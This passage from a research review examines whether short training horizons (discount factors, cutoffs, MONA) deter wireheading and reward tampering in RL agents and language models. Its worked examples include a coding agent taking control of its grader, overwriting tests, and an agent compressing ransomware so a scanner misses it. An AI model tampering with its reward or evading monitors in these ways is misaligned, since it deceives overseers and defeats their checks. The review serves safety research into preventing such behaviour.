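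An agent that resets its needs on the first step collects the 0.75 immediately and can still go on to the goal. Metoyer computed the returns of routes that did both in 200 layouts of DoorKey, and the best route in each was worth at least 1.46. The trained agents averaged about 0.7 on the same layouts. They therefore wireheaded because they failed to learn a better policy, not because the discounted objective favoured it. However, Metoyer's calculation used the full grid, while the agents saw only a seven-by-seven area around them, so the best policy available to them may have been worth somewhat less.

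The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, and they didn't focus solely on the reset either. They used it on 6 to 27 per cent of steps, depending on the settings, compared with the 14 per cent expected from choosing evenly among the seven actions. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Metoyer suggests, without having tested it, that near-random behaviour already kept the needs low, and that frequent rewards from resetting then outweighed the rare reward for reaching the goal.

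A small penalty for each reset solved the problem. In one version of DoorKey, 1 of 20 runs solved the task with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. In a simplified version of the game, a perfect planner would stop resetting once the penalty exceeded about 0.011. At 0.01, the trained agents still reset often enough to fail the task. At 0.1, some still reset occasionally, but they also reached the goal.

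Metoyer also tried changing γ, in runs without the reset action. Some agents had learned to drop the key and pick it up again repeatedly, because each pick-up satisfied a need. Metoyer predicted that lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 would reduce the number of runs with this habit from 7 in 10 to 2 at most, but it stayed at 7. In other runs, switching off a routine rescaling step in PPO reduced the number from 27 in 60 to none. Without that step, though, agents given only the task reward never learned DoorKey. The γ test had only ten runs per setting, but it shows that a calculation about γ can be a poor guide to what a network learns.

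These results support Turner's claim that training on reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent that maximises it. They also show that a designer could prove wireheading doesn't increase discounted return at the chosen γ and still end up with an agent that wireheads instead of doing its task.

### Asking language models about delay

Several teams have measured time preference in language models by offering them hypothetical choices about money. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. In the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay in days, k was about 0.013 for people, so money loses half its value when it is about 77 days away. The models' k was three to eight times lower, so money would have to be roughly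 230 to 615 days away to lose half its value.

Training with γ = 1 is not a good explanation for this patience, because γ applies to tokens or turns in training, while the months in a question about money are only words in the prompt. The model receives any reward for its answer at the same point whether it picks the early sum or the late one, so even a steep discount per token would put no direct pressure on that choice.

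The measured preferences are also unstable. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that reasoning step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. They also asked the smaller model to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, given a deadline of one to five years. It chose the larger sum about half the time, even though that money would arrive after the deadline, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. The leading commercial models they tested chose correctly 95 to 100 per cent of the time. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it covers lacked even the basic pattern of discounting, in which a model is more likely to wait when the premium is larger and less likely to wait when the delay is longer.

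A question's wording affects what the answer measures. The prompts in *EconEvals* (2025) ask the model to choose "for a user", so they measure the advice it would give. Some specify an interest rate to check whether the model can apply it consistently. In an example from *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a researcher asked a model to explain its choices between 20 cents in four weeks and smaller sums sooner. The model replied that it had no use for money and had estimated a typical human discount rate. Such explanations are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, but it may plausibly have made these choices by imitating people.

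The answers do depend on activity inside the model that researchers can change. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the activity of one layer, with no further training, and the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one rose about 3.4 times. They describe this evidence as suggestive. Stated choices can therefore help predict how a model will answer similar questions or advise a user. But these choices provide little evidence about whether an agent would give up reward now to control its reward later, because the model's answers don't affect any reward it receives. Testing that requires a task like Camera Dropbox, in which the agent has to take steps to tamper before it gains anything.

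## Can a horizon be long enough for useful work and too short for wireheading?

A discount that deters an agent from slow wireheading also deters it from slow, useful work. An agent with γ = 0.9 won't spend 50 unrewarded steps seizing its reward signal, even to get a hundred times its usual reward, nor will it spend them building a machine that doubles its output. A designer who relies on γ therefore needs wireheading to take longer than the work, and often much longer.

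### How much longer wireheading has to take

Suppose an agent earns r per step from routine work. A useful project takes w unrewarded steps and then brings u per step forever. Wireheading takes k unrewarded steps and then brings R per step, where R is more than u. The agent prefers the project to routine work if γʷu is more than r, which sets a minimum for γ. It prefers the project to wireheading if γʷu is more than γᵏR, which sets a maximum. The maximum is above the minimum only if

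k/w > ln(R/r) / ln(u/r)

The table gives this ratio, which is how many times as long as the project wireheading has to take before any γ will serve:

| Reward from the project | Wireheading brings 10r | Wireheading brings 100r | Wireheading brings 10¹⁶r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1r | 24 | 48 | 387 |
| 2r | 3.3 | 6.6 | 53 |
| 5r | 1.4 | 2.9 | 23 |

Suppose a project takes 100 steps and doubles the agent's routine reward r, while wireheading takes 1,000 steps and raises the reward to 10r. The agent then chooses the project for any discount factor γ between about 0.9931 and 0.9982. If wireheading takes only 300 steps, no γ makes the agent choose the project. It sticks to routine work when γ is below about 0.992 and wireheads when γ is higher.

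A cap on reward makes it easier to find a horizon that is long enough for useful work but too short for wireheading. If the project already earns the maximum reward, wireheading can't earn more, so a discounting agent will prefer the project as long as wireheading takes longer.

A hard cutoff also narrows the gap. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that counts rewards up to M steps ahead and ignores the rest. In the example above, the 100-step project pays off within the cutoff if M is more than 200. The agent ignores any reward from wireheading that takes longer than M steps, whatever R is. The cutoff can therefore allow the project and rule out wireheading if wireheading takes more than about twice as long as the project, compared with 53 times as long for the largest reward in the table.

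The cutoff is less strict in training than this suggests. Rewards beyond M steps don't directly reinforce the current action, but they shape how the agent acts a few steps later, and those actions affect the rewards inside the current window. Farquhar and colleagues call the result hard to predict, though probably safer than training on the whole episode.

### How OpenAI Five's horizon grew

OpenAI Five shows why developers lengthen horizons when their algorithms allow it. It was a team of five neural networks that OpenAI trained to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the networks chose an action roughly every 0.133 seconds, or about 20,000 steps per game.

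During one training run of OpenAI Five, OpenAI (2018) raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life of reward from 46 seconds of play to five minutes. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO, the algorithm used to train OpenAI Five, was half a second. A scaled-up version of PPO was enough for the longer horizons, although many researchers, including the team, had expected them to require fundamentally new methods.

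*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a still higher γ of 1 − 1/6,300, or about 0.99984. The last column below uses the earlier wireheading formula to show how long a planner with each γ would go without reward to multiply its reward by ten.

| γ | Half-life | Effective horizon | Longest preparation for ten times the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 46 seconds | 67 seconds | 2.6 minutes |
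| 0.9997 | 5 minutes | 7 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 0.99984 | 10 minutes | 14 minutes | 32 minutes |

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) took a skilled agent with an effective horizon of three minutes and continued its training with different values of γ. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the earlier version of itself, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank as the horizon grew. OpenAI Five, the system described in the paper, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019.

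The algorithm traced the effects of the networks' internal memory back over only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds. Rewards from much later in the game still influenced training because the networks also learned to estimate future return, and these estimates carried information about those rewards back to earlier steps. Limiting the tracing to a few steps therefore doesn't give an agent a short horizon.

### Why language models train without a discount

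*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* explains why nearly all language-model training uses γ = 1. A response has a finite length, so the sum of rewards stays finite without a discount. In many set-ups, the model also gets only one reward, at the end of the response, such as 1 for a correct answer. With γ = 1, every token then has the same return, however long the response is. With OpenAI Five's γ of 0.9997, the return at the first token of a correct 10,000-token response would be only about 5 per cent of the full reward.

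The length of the episode then limits the horizon. An episode ends when the model produces an end-of-response token or the response reaches a maximum length. Until then, the final reward has its full weight at every step. Suppose a coding agent can use 100,000 tokens and would need 90,000 of them to take control of the program that grades its work. Taking control would increase the agent's return if it raised the expected final reward at all. The agent wouldn't lose any earlier reward by preparing for so long, because honest work is also rewarded only at the end.

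Developers sometimes limit the length of responses. One method in the survey, ThinkPrune, gives no reward to any response over a set number of tokens and lowers the limit in successive rounds of training. The limit is meant to shorten the model's reasoning, but it would also block slow tampering. A developer who wanted the model to do longer work would have to raise the limit, which would leave more room for tampering.

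A discount would deter tampering only in some cases. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, honest work succeeds with probability p, and tampering always succeeds but takes d more tokens. Tampering then has the higher return if γᵈ is more than p. At γ = 0.9999, a model that succeeds honestly 90 per cent of the time would gain by tampering only if tampering took fewer than about 1,050 extra tokens. A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time would gain even if it took 23,000. The discount therefore protects least on the hardest tasks. If tampering is quicker than honest work, as when a model can overwrite a test instead of writing a difficult program, the discount makes tampering more attractive.

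### Task length and training horizon

Language models can now do much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines this as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes, and found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skills models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

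The trend is more certain than the exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR estimates how long a task takes people from successful attempts and treats the estimate as exact. Accounting for failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon reported as 110 minutes could be anywhere from about 48 minutes to more than four hours. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

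METR's time horizon measures human effort, so it can't be converted into a discount factor. At OpenAI Five's pace of one action every 0.133 seconds, 110 minutes would be about 50,000 steps, and a half-life that long would require a γ of about 0.999986. If a language model needed 500 actions for a task that takes a human 110 minutes, a γ of 0.9986 per action would give a half-life as long as the task. A model might also complete a long task without training on episodes that long, by combining skills learned from text and shorter tasks.

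The dilemma gets harder as developers give models longer projects, because w in the earlier formula increases but k doesn't increase with it. The time needed for wireheading depends instead on how well the designers protect the reward process. For example, a γ high enough for a week-long project gives no protection against an exploit that takes an afternoon.

Long horizons are also difficult to use when nobody can quickly tell whether the work succeeded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. For this kind of work, developers have a practical reason, apart from safety, to reward promising steps before the outcome is known.

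### Putting the foresight in the reward

An agent can do long work with a short horizon if the reward for each step already reflects that step's long-term usefulness. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) uses this idea to improve performance. The goal is to maximise total reward over a fixed number of steps, but common algorithms become unstable when γ is too close to 1. Tessler and Mannor therefore keep γ lower and train the agent only on a substitute reward, which a second network produces. They train this network on pairs of stretches of the agent's past behaviour, so that the stretch that earned more true reward gets the higher discounted sum of substitute reward.

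Tessler and Mannor tested the method on Hopper, a simulated robot that the agent controls for up to 1,000 steps. The scores are undiscounted totals of the original reward, averaged over five training runs:

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Ordinary reward | Substitute reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 414 | 801 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
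| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 1 | no discount | 1,474 | 1,331 |

With the substitute reward, an agent with an effective horizon of 50 steps did almost as well as an ordinary agent with a horizon of 100, but results varied widely between runs, and agents with the shortest horizons still did poorly. The substitute didn't help at γ = 1, where the problem is unstable learning rather than short-sightedness. The method also needs much more computation, though no extra experience in the environment.

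This is good evidence that reward can supply some of the foresight that a low γ removes, but the method wouldn't prevent wireheading. Tessler and Mannor prove that a suitable substitute reward exists for any γ above 0. They divide the reward at step t by γᵗ, which cancels the discount. At γ = 0.9, for example, the substitute makes a reward 100 steps away about 38,000 times as large. The agent then has the same objective as one that doesn't discount, so if tampering raises the total reward, the substitute rewards tampering too.

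The cancellation can't work at γ = 0, when the agent ignores everything after the present step. The agent gives the same score to any two sequences that start with the same step, even if one ends well and the other badly. A well-chosen reward can still lead a myopic agent to the best policy, as Pitis's result implies, but that reward can't rank every sequence of events correctly.

Whether a short horizon protects against wireheading therefore depends on where the foresight comes from. Reward tweaking learns from what earned reward, including any successful tampering. MONA uses approval from an overseer who doesn't see the results.

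For language models, γ is therefore often the wrong setting to look at. A developer can keep γ = 1 within each turn and still prevent later rewards from reinforcing earlier turns, which amounts to ending the training episode after every turn. The model can then write thousands of tokens in a turn without any incentive from training to prepare an exploit for the next turn.

### What a short horizon costs

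When an agent gets its reward only at the end of a task, it has to work out which of its earlier actions helped, a problem known as credit assignment. Leike and colleagues object that myopic training leaves this problem to the user and limits the agent's ingenuity. They prefer to have the user judge outcomes, train a model to predict those judgements, and let a far-sighted agent find ways to reach outcomes the model scores highly. They assume that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. They accept that myopic agents might be good enough for tasks where people can easily tell which steps help.

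Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood how good it was only after the game. An overseer judging the move in advance would probably have rejected it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, and advise developers to improve their monitoring first. They think developers can probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it does catastrophic harm, but expect this to become less reliable as agents become more capable. In one hypothetical example, an agent that is supposed to make money online starts sending ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If the developers then penalise the agent for triggering the scanner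 in ordinary training, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to compress the code, because that wouldn't look more useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest that MONA may already be worth using where developers can't tolerate even a low rate of hidden failures.

### Would developers accept the cost?

A common objection to short horizons is that developers who use them will lose out to competitors who don't. Leike and colleagues hold that safe training methods shouldn't cost more or perform worse than the alternatives, because otherwise developers have an incentive to build unsafe agents. The evidence on performance partly supports the objection. OpenAI Five won more games with a longer horizon, and in Ma and colleagues' experiments with phone-style apps, γ = 1 worked better than a discount for every model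 size.

One reply is that an agent that earns more reward isn't always more useful. In MONA's programming experiment, the short-sighted agents earned less reward in training but wrote better programs. Farquhar and colleagues also argue that MONA agents could surpass human performance, since an overseer can recognise a good step without being able to come up with it. Developers could keep using ordinary training wherever they have a dependable measure of success, as in Go.

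The reply is convincing when customers can find out that the reward is faulty, but weaker when the fault is hidden. In the programming experiment, a customer who saw only the training rewards would have chosen the far-sighted agents.
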